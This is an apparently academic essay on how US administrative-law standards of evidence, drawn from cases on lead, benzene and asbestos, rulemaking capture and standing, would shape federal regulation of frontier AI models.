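Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because the rules will produce the missing evidence.

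They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Without a legal duty to document dangers, companies have an incentive not to write them down. Lawyers commonly warn that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit.

Developers might object that these duties are burdensome and will lead to stricter controls. Casper and his co-authors answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this, and that officials would add restrictions only if the new information persuaded them to. They are less convincing when they treat the burden of covering too many companies as a little extra paperwork. That may be true of registration, but an independent assessment can take months of staff time and requires access to valuable secrets.

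The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 statement itself called for more transparency, early warning systems and reports of harm. The later California report, which has several of the same authors, recommends policies that generate evidence, and it counts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani wants to avoid paralysis when good evidence is lacking. Both camps could probably support most of the hypothetical frontier model rule, which mainly requires testing and reporting. They would be more likely to disagree about a power to block a release, and a court would also examine the evidence for that power more closely.

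### Leaded petrol and nuclear waste

American judges have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), makers of lead additives and oil refiners challenged an EPA rule that gradually reduced the lead in petrol. Everyone agreed that lead was toxic in high concentrations and that car exhaust produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Nobody can tell where lead came from once it is in the blood, so the EPA could not isolate the harm from petrol.

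EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, came with a scientific review of the health hazards. After reading the comments, the agency concluded that it could not identify the exact amount of airborne lead that was dangerous. It published a new proposal and a second review, which focused on how much lead from petrol contributed to people's total exposure. A third review accompanied the final rule in November 1973 and discussed the studies on both sides.

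The companies argued that the Clean Air Act, which let EPA control additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health," required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Two of the three judges who first heard the case agreed that EPA needed more proof, and they cancelled the rule. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) explains that they required evidence that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard for a substantial part of the population.

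The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it, and that a law about danger therefore allows an agency to act before anyone is hurt. He defined danger as a combination of probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify regulation. In a passage quoted by the Environmental Law Reporter, the majority said it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" under such a statute.

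EPA still had to give adequate reasons, and it did so in its three reviews. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the 1976 decision notes that much of the relevant evidence did not exist until EPA began its research. The agency also matched its remedy to its confidence by reducing lead over five years instead of banning it at once. In 1977 Congress endorsed the majority's approach by changing the statute's wording to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

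Thomas McGarity considers the removal of lead from gasoline a striking success for environmental regulation, but refiners replaced it with MTBE, an additive that polluted groundwater across the country. An agency acting on early evidence should also examine what companies and users are likely to do instead. For example, a strict rule for AI models offered by American companies could push some users towards less carefully monitored ones.

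In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to treat an uncertain risk as negligible. It had told its licensing boards to assume, when considering a new power plant's environmental effects, that buried nuclear waste would never leak. Nobody had yet built a permanent storage site, and the commission admitted that the assumption might be wrong. The D.C. Circuit struck it down.

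All eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science," a court must generally be "at its most deferential." The commission had disclosed the uncertainty and used cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis, including about gases that would escape before the waste was sealed. An AI agency could cite *Baltimore Gas* to defend a rule based on a disputed forecast, as could a government that decided frontier models were probably safe. But deference on scientific predictions did not excuse an agency from considering an obvious alternative, as the same Court's decision in the airbag case showed 18 days later.

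### Benzene and asbestos

In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the studies that established this involved much higher exposures. Turkish shoemakers in one set of studies had breathed 150 to 650 parts per million. OSHA's policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the rule, it asked commenters whether companies could achieve 1 part per million but not whether 10 was dangerous.

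The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit. A fifth justice, Rehnquist, voted against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally given OSHA too much power. Scalia, in *A Note on the Benzene Case*, complained that the split decision gave "no conclusive answer to any legal question" beyond whether this one regulation was valid.

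Stevens's opinion requires less certainty than its reputation suggests. OSHA had to find a significant risk, but this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket." The agency did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be significant.

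He also suggested that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the legal limit. The results would show whether the limit was low enough and give the agency evidence for tightening it. Casper and his co-authors later made much the same argument for process regulation of AI.

The Benzene opinion shows why a company's reasons for caution may not be enough for a regulator. In 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That was prudent, but the justices rejected similar reasoning in Benzene. An agency under a similar statute would have to explain why the danger was significant. OSHA did this for benzene and set the limit at 1 part per million again in 1987.

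In *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the 1991 asbestos case, the problem was EPA's analysis of alternatives and costs, not its evidence of danger. Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos kills. EPA had spent ten years on a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products, and estimated that the rule would save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. But the Toxic Substances Control Act allowed EPA to act only against "unreasonable" risks and required it to use the "least burdensome" adequate measure. EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly assessing warning labels or controls on particular uses. The Fifth Circuit calculated that, for one group of products, companies would spend $200 million to $300 million to prevent about seven deaths over 13 years.

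The judges also faulted EPA for reasons that had less to do with the statute's wording. EPA had not adequately considered whether brakes made without asbestos might cause more road deaths. It had also based some of its estimates on exposure data that it revealed only after the public hearings, so nobody could challenge them. The *Portland Cement* judges had objected to similar secrecy in 1973.

After this defeat, EPA did not restrict another chemical under the same provision until 2019. Manufacturers stopped using asbestos in most American products anyway because demand fell and they feared lawsuits, but some imports and industrial uses continued. In 2016 Congress deleted the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. In March 2024 EPA banned the continuing uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, though it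 gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to comply. Companies challenged that rule in the Fifth Circuit too. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the plan weeks later.

### What the statutes required and what judges added

The outcomes of these cases owe a great deal to the words Congress used.

| Case | What the agency did | What the statute required | What judges demanded of the reasoning |
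|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* | Cut lead in petrol | Emissions that "will endanger" health | A reasoned choice that dealt with conflicting studies |
| *Baltimore Gas* | Assumed buried waste would not leak | Consideration of environmental effects | Openness about the uncertainty |
| *Benzene* | Cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 | A finding of significant risk | Not the ground of the decision |
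| *Corrosion Proof Fittings* | Phased out most asbestos products | The least burdensome protection from unreasonable risk | Disclosure of data and study of the dangers of substitutes |

The two *Ethyl* decisions come closest to an experiment, because two groups of judges in the same court considered the same rule and the same evidence. The first group thought the statute required proof of harm and struck down the rule. The second thought a significant risk was enough and upheld it.

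The year after the Benzene case, the Supreme Court reviewed OSHA's workplace limit on cotton dust and held that the statute did not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits when it set limits for toxic substances, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981). EPA, by contrast, lost its asbestos rule partly because it neglected this kind of analysis. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1979 that most lawsuits over EPA's rules depended on procedure or the meaning of a statute, not on scientific issues.

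Under hard-look review alone, courts examine the agency's reasoning and do not require a minimum probability of harm. An agency can usually satisfy that review with thin evidence, as EPA did in *Ethyl*.

An AI statute that required proof of "actual harm" would prevent an agency from acting before a disaster. A statute covering models that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public would leave it room to act earlier, and a balancing test like the one in the FRONTIER Act would require it to weigh costs as well. If Congress wants an agency to act on small chances of very large losses, it should say so in the statute, because the agency can no longer count on the "great deference" that the *Ethyl* majority gave EPA's interpretation of its statute, now that *Loper Bright* has ended *Chevron*.

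### Pricing a catastrophe of unknown probability

Suppose a frontier AI rule costs $200 million a year and would prevent a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in losses. Experts put the chance of this disaster in any one year between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If the rule works perfectly, its yearly benefit is the expected loss, which is $1 trillion multiplied by that chance.

| Yearly probability | Expected loss per year | Compared with the $200 million cost |
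|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | One-twentieth of the cost |
| 1 in 5,000 | $200 million | Equal to the cost |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Five times the cost |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 50 times the cost |

The expected loss runs from $10 million to $10 billion, so the rule could cost far more than it is worth or far less. An agency could not defend choosing a probability of 1 in 100 because it is the most alarming figure, or 1 in 1,000 because it looks like a sensible compromise. It would also struggle to defend the rule by writing only that a catastrophe is possible and that no price is too high to prevent one, because the same argument would support a rule costing $200 billion.

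The agency needs good reasons to think the probability is above 1 in 5,000, but it does not need an exact figure. It could divide the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose the evidence supports a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group attempts a major attack with a frontier model in a given year, a 1 in 10 chance that such an attempt gets past the model's safeguards, and a 1 in 20 chance that defenders then fail to contain the damage. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster that year, for an expected loss of $500 million. Commenters could dispute each figure separately, using test results or records of past attacks.

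Averaging the experts' estimates would be riskier. If the agency gave 98% of the weight to the lowest estimate and 2% to the highest, the expected loss would still be about $210 million, slightly more than the cost of the rule. Almost all of that loss comes from the highest estimate, so a challenger would ask what supports it. If the only support was one survey with no explanation of its method, the agency's case would fail.

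The calculation also assumes that the rule always works. If it prevented only one such disaster in ten, the probability of disaster would have to exceed 1 in 500 to justify the cost. The agency would need evidence about the safeguards as well as the danger, and tests of how models behave have the weaknesses described earlier.

A cheaper alternative can raise the probability needed to justify the stricter rule. If a reporting and testing rule cost $20 million a year and prevented a quarter of the expected loss, it would be worth having at any probability above 1 in 12,500. The agency would then have to justify the stricter rule's extra $180 million by the additional losses it prevents, which requires a probability of about 1 in 4,200. EPA lost the asbestos case partly because it skipped this kind of comparison. At 1 in 10,000, the agency could defend the cheaper rule but not the stricter one,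 and it could use the reports to decide whether to go further.

These sums would matter more under some statutes than others. Under a law like the one in *Ethyl*, the agency could argue that a small chance of a trillion-dollar loss is a danger in itself. The old asbestos law would probably have required the agency to show a comparison much like this one.

### Inaction rarely needs a record

If the agency looked at the same range of estimates and did nothing, it would usually not have to explain itself. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections because the agency had never approved them as safe and effective for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law unless Congress has given them a standard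 to apply.

The Court took a similar approach to broader failures to act in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups sued, claiming that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that it had a duty to preserve. All nine justices ruled against them, holding that section 706 lets a court compel an agency to act only when the agency has failed to take "a discrete agency action that it is required to take." A general duty to protect land was too broad to qualify, and a general duty to keep frontier AI safe probably would be too.

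There are good reasons to treat action and inaction differently. Every agency ignores thousands of possible problems because its staff and money are limited, and judges who reviewed all those choices would end up running the agency. A rule also restricts people's freedom in a way that inaction does not.

For a risk like catastrophic AI misuse, though, the effect is lopsided. A developer that objects to a $200 million rule can demand to see the evidence and ask a judge to strike the rule down. People who would suffer from the disaster have no similar right if the agency never proposes a rule. They might not get into court, because federal judges normally require a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a 1 in 5,000 chance that everyone shares may not count. Casper and his co-authors worry that demands for evidence favour delay, and administrative law also favours delay in this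 respect. The imbalance is smaller once a rule exists, because the airbag case requires an agency to defend a repeal.

### Petitions and deadlines

An agency that refuses a petition for a new rule must normally state its grounds, so a petition can force it to give at least some explanation. In 1999 environmental organisations and others petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, arguing that it lacked the authority and that regulation would be unwise anyway, partly because the science was uncertain and partly because regulating might interfere with the President's climate diplomacy.

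In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against EPA. It held that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, although such review is "extremely limited" and "highly deferential." The Clean Air Act required EPA to judge whether greenhouse gases endangered health or welfare, so it could not refuse for reasons unrelated to that question. The majority wrote that EPA "must say so" if the science was too uncertain for any reasoned judgement.

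A similar petition on frontier AI could ask an agency to require incident reports or testing for internal use. The petitioners could attach their own evidence, which the agency would have to consider. They would first need a statute that gave the agency power over AI models and specified what it must decide. The process could also take years. EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger the public in 2009, ten years after the petition, and issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010. The Trump administration has since moved to withdraw the finding.

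Deadlines work faster because they turn a general responsibility into the discrete duty that *Norton* requires. Congress could order an agency to decide by a fixed date, and every year after that, whether any frontier models pose an unreasonable risk. The agency would have to publish its reasons either way, so even a decision that no rule was necessary would have a record. If the agency missed the date, a court could order it to decide, though not what to decide. Without a deadline, people can still sue over unreasonable delay, but judges often let agencies take years.

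EPA issued the lead rule in response to a court order of this kind. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA, and on October 28, 1973 the D.C. Circuit gave the agency 30 days to decide whether to regulate lead for health reasons. EPA issued its final rule on November 28, after almost three years of work on the problem and two rounds of public comments. An AI agency without such preparation could meet a 30-day deadline, but its rule would be much easier to overturn.

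## Do the regulated companies control the record?

An agency working to a court deadline needs data quickly, and the companies it regulates usually have most of it. Frontier AI developers hold the models, the training records and the unpublished test results. They can pay engineers and lawyers to write long technical comments, and they can sue if the final rule ignores them. A duty to build a record could therefore strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for expertise, though those companies have a stake in the answer.

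An agency can use companies' expertise without being captured by them. If a developer points out that a government test is faulty and the agency corrects it, the public gains too. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without proving regulatory capture. A critic would also have to show that the companies caused the match and that it harmed the public.

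### How information capture works

Companies can gain control of a decision without bribing officials or offering them jobs. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes information capture, in which participants submit so much complex material that only the best-resourced can keep up. The duties that are supposed to keep an agency honest encourage participants to do this.

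Anyone who wants to challenge a rule in court must normally have raised the objection during the comment period, in enough detail for the agency to answer it. In *Mossville Environmental Action Now v. EPA* (2004), public interest groups lost several claims against an air pollution rule because they had not filed written comments. A careful lawyer therefore submits every objection and all the supporting data. Appeals courts limit the length of briefs, but Wagner (2011) points out that administrative law does not regulate the flow of information or ensure that participants can keep up with it.

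The agency then has to read everything, because a single unanswered comment could get the rule overturned. Its staff consult the companies before publishing anything, and they write longer and more technical proposals to head off objections. Soon only insiders can follow the file. A campaign group with two scientists cannot check hundreds of pages of engineering data in 60 days, so it spends its money elsewhere. When the comment period closes, the agency faces detailed objections and a credible threat to sue only from the companies, so its safest response is to give way.

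A developer could do the same to a frontier model rule by submitting thousands of test transcripts and arguing that each one undermines the agency's method. The agency could not ignore them, and few university laboratories could analyse them in time.

One weakness of the theory is that an agency can answer comments without making the changes they request, and Love found that agencies often do this with well-resourced groups. Evidence is needed to determine whether a greater volume of comments gives a group more influence.

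### What happened at other agencies

Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence over rules. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. This may be because companies sent better comments, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an open comment period gives everyone an equal chance to influence a rule.

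Much of the influence may come earlier. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) examined EPA's files on 90 rules for toxic air emissions, whose court challenges Wagner later traced. They chose EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting ordinary capture, so any imbalance would more likely come from the process than from compliant staff.

Before EPA published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule, such as meetings, letters and phone calls. Public interest groups averaged 0.7 and state regulators nine. EPA's formal requests for information accounted for another 86 written communications per rule.

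Officials had good reasons for these contacts. One told an interviewer that without industry's help EPA would write ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating." Companies also saw a chance to influence the rules. An official at one corporation described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to EPA before the agency had really begun its own process. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact." Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, has compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that takes place elsewhere.

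The comment period was only slightly less lopsided. On average, industry supplied 81% of the comments on each rule and public interest groups supplied 4%. Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups commented on 48% of them. EPA discussed about 22 significant issues per rule and made changes on 13. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

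These figures for changes are less reliable than the counts of contacts. The student coders often disagreed about how to classify a change, and could not consistently tell large changes from small ones. Wagner and colleagues also assumed that every weakening change came from industry. The number of such changes rose with the number of industry comments, but also with the number of public interest comments, probably because contentious rules attract more of both. Some of the tendency toward weakening could also have arisen without industry influence, because deleting a requirement is less likely than adding one to force a second round of comments.

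Environmental groups forced EPA to act but had little part in deciding what the rules required. EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues think public interest groups brought most or all of the suits that led to those deadlines. Haste may even have made the agency depend more on industry data. If Congress gives an AI regulator a deadline, it should also give the regulator a source of evidence other than the developers.

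Companies get another chance to influence a major rule when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied OMB, but not when only public interest groups did.

### What companies contribute on AI

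Air toxics rules rarely make the news, whereas AI policy attracts comments from academics, artists, trade unions and thousands of private citizens. Companies should therefore find it harder to dominate the comments on AI policy, though they have other ways to influence it.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews as a channel of industry influence. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned the capture of academic research. Information management, the channel closest to Wagner's theory, came fourth, with nine. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. These findings are the opinions of a small group, not measured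 cases of capture.

Tran and colleagues collected public comments on AI submitted to federal agencies, which can be used to test part of that theory. The comments came from 40 dockets (the public files for individual proposals or requests) at ten agencies. Each docket had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract citations from the remaining 2,664 comments. In a hand-labelled sample, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their type.

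Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group but only about 27% of the total. The study counts trade associations separately, so industry's full share was higher. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table gives each other group's citations as a multiple of the business figure for comments of equal length, so 2 means twice as many.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
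|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, including the universities' figures for government and legal sources and the trade associations' figure for research. The trade associations' heavy use of legal sources is less likely to be. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies write informally and their associations make the case in regulators' language.

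Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56% cited work by their own organisation at least once, but 38 commenters made 55% of the 3,817 self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, so the figures do not support the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities, although the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

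Across all research citations, the share of preprints did not differ reliably between types of commenter, so citing unreviewed work is not specific to companies. About 44% of the individual preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more may still do so.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion is fair for what they measured, but the study could miss the problem in two ways. It compares comments of equal length, although Wagner's theory is largely about volume. It also counts references to outside sources, while a developer's main advantage is data that nobody else has. A company with the only test results on a dangerous capability can influence a rule with one uncited sentence, or by leaving the results out.

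Citations also do not measure influence. The sample includes both proposed rules and requests for information, in which an agency gathers views without committing to a rule. Many of the 40 dockets have produced no regulation, so there is often no outcome to compare with what commenters wanted. The study's finding that companies have not crowded other people's evidence out of these files is encouraging, but it does not show whether officials used that evidence.

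### Influence without a record

The White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an executive order on May 21, 2026. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. The draft also ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

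News organisations agree that David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, telephoned Trump that morning. Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, recounts reports that the call surprised White House staff because officials had believed Sacks supported the order. Sacks warned that the order would slow innovation and help China. He had also begun to worry that voluntary review could become mandatory.

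Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop AI models, influenced Trump's decision not to sign the order. The Washington Post reported that calls from the two men and Sacks convinced him. Semafor reported much the same, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) placed all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. One of Axios' sources said the main reason Trump didn't sign was that he "just hates regulation."

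Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79% favoured government testing of models before release. Supporters of the order learned of Sacks's objection from the press after the decision. With a public docket, they could have read and answered it before the decision.

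Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The review period had fallen to 30 days, and technology companies had reportedly asked for 14. Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the change the industry's "latest victory." The public has seen no analysis comparing 30 days with 14 or 90, though there may have been good reasons for choosing 30.

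Something similar happened in September, when Trump announced a pact with AI companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Zuckerberg and a White House state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he also drafted the pact. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

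In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that the government has no reliable process for working through such disagreements, so policy depends on whom the president spoke to last. Companies also had privileged access when EPA wrote the air toxics rules, but EPA logged the contacts, so researchers could count them. The evidence about May 2026 consists of anonymous sources and denials.

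A record requirement would probably not have saved the order, however. If an agency had proposed the 90-day review as a binding rule, Sacks could still have telephoned Trump, and Trump could have told the agency to drop the proposal. Courts rarely make an agency finish a rule it has abandoned. A record requirement offers more protection against a rule written to suit one company than against a phone call that stops a rule.

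### Who can sue?

A threat to sue in federal court is credible only if the person making it has standing. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must have a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, the challenged action must have caused it, and a favorable ruling must be likely to remedy it. A developer that has to pay for tests under a new rule easily meets all three requirements.

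People who think a rule is too weak have a harder time getting into court. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* wanted the government to consider endangered species when it funded projects abroad. Two of their members had travelled to see the animals and hoped to go back, but they had no definite plans, and the Court found no imminent injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court ruled unanimously that a group of doctors could not sue over looser rules on an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used.

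A small risk of harm can sometimes be enough to give a group standing to sue. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions from a ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The lower of two estimates put each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the exemptions at about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the D.C. Circuit inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer and accepted that the group had standing.

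That reasoning works badly for an AI catastrophe. If 500,000 members each face an independent 1 in 200,000 risk, the expected number of victims is 2.5, and the chance that at least one member falls ill is about 92%. But a disaster with a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening would strike everyone or no one, so the chance that any member suffers stays at 1 in 5,000 however many members a group recruits.

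This could make a frontier AI rule more lopsided than the air toxics rules in one respect. People who live near a coke oven breathe its fumes, so environmental groups could find members with standing to sue, and the groups won most of the cases they took to judgment. An AI regulator would know that developers could sue over a rule that was too strict, but it could be much less sure that anyone could sue over one that was too weak, so it might write its record mainly to satisfy the developers.

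Congress cannot abolish the constitutional test, but it can create rights that make the test easier to meet. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that, on their reading of the law, a political organisation had to disclose. If an AI statute entitled the public to summaries of safety tests, a researcher who needed a missing summary would have a better claim than someone who feared a catastrophe. The researcher's claim might still fail, because the Court has since asked for evidence that missing information caused further harm.

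### Making participation less unequal

More procedure will not necessarily help. Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that lawyers exaggerate how well procedural rules prevent capture, and according to Wagner, some of those rules make capture worse. Useful remedies would have to change who supplies the evidence or let outsiders see who has been talking to the agency.

Logging outside contacts is the cheapest option. EPA did it voluntarily for the air toxics rules, perhaps because evidence of long consultation helps when a company sues. Judges have not consistently required it. The D.C. Circuit criticised undisclosed lobbying of the FCC in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), but in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) it allowed EPA to leave a meeting with President Carter out of the file, reasoning that the rule still needed factual support in the record. An AI statute could require the agency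 to publish the date, participants and subject of every outside meeting from the day it starts drafting, and any documents it received. Other groups would then know what they had to answer, but they would still need the money to do so, and the log would not cover calls to the president.

Public evaluators would give the agency evidence of its own. The United States already has CAISI, but Kahn notes that its experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the cyber expertise found in the intelligence agencies. Capacity is another problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, the agency would have about six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. An agency that could not review six at once would have to borrow staff or accept the developers' own results.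 The evaluators would also need a legal right of access, which Apollo and Transluce do not have at OpenAI.

Funding outside experts would help people answer technical comments as well as read them. In 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay lawyers and experts for groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in its rulemakings. Critics complained that much of the money went to groups that agreed with the commission's staff, and Congress later abolished the programme. California's utilities regulator instead has the utility compensate consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to a decision. An AI agency could use a similar test and have a separate body award the money, so that officials would not decide which of their critics to fund. Small groups would still need some of the money in advance, because they cannot hire an expert on the chance of repayment.

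None of this replaces data that only a developer has. Congress could require companies to hand over all their evaluations, including failed and abandoned ones, so that they could not submit only the flattering results. It could also bar a company from attacking a rule in court with data it had withheld from the agency. Developers could fairly claim confidentiality for some of this material, and trade secret protections would apply. But for the air toxics rules, EPA's formal requests produced plenty of information, nearly all of it from the companies it was regulating. A developer can disclose every test it has run and still have avoided the one that would have revealed the danger, so the agency also needs evaluators who can run that test themselves.

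## Does the requirement slow or deter rulemaking?

Logging meetings, testing models independently and answering technical comments would take staff time that an AI regulator could spend on other rules. Many administrative lawyers think federal agencies already do so much of this work that they finish important rules years late or never begin them. Donald Elliott, the former EPA general counsel, named this problem "ossification" at a conference in 1990. Most later work starts from *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992).

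According to the thesis, officials try to answer every objection because they cannot tell which one a court will consider important. Longer answers need more studies and more lawyers, which makes each rule more expensive. An agency on a fixed budget can therefore issue fewer rules, and it has an incentive to use tools with lighter duties, such as guidance or action against one company at a time. McGarity thought a rule might take five years by the time he wrote, whereas in the 1960s the Federal Trade Commission had needed one or two years after a proposal.

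Evidence that explanations have grown longer does not prove that agencies make fewer rules. Congress might raise the agency's budget, for example, or officials might learn what judges want.

### Car safety

The most cited example is NHTSA, the agency in the airbag case. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) argues that NHTSA's legal environment had pushed it away from general rules and towards recalling defective cars. The agency lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. In one of them, brought by Chrysler in 1972, judges rejected most of its first passive restraints rule because it had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely enough. Judges also wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was practicable. NHTSA could hardly supply this, since the rule was meant to make carmakers adopt technology that few cars had. An AI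 regulator would have the same difficulty if it required a safeguard that no developer had yet deployed.

Courts were much more accommodating about recalls. NHTSA only had to show that a safety part had failed more than a trivial number of times, without proving why it failed or that anyone had crashed. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. They were a poor substitute for rules, because few crashes result from defects. In a later federal survey of 5,471 crashes, vehicle condition accounted for 130.

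*Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), given to a Senate subcommittee, argues that the dates do not fit the claim that the 1972 defeats frightened NHTSA into issuing fewer rules. The agency issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before the defeats. The average fell to 19 a year in the following decade. Proposals dropped sharply after October 1974, when Congress overrode a rule on ignition interlocks, devices that stopped a car from starting until its occupants fastened their seatbelts. NHTSA's budget was also shrinking. Coglianese estimated that only about 2% of the agency's rules led to a court decision, and NHTSA won 61% of those cases outright.

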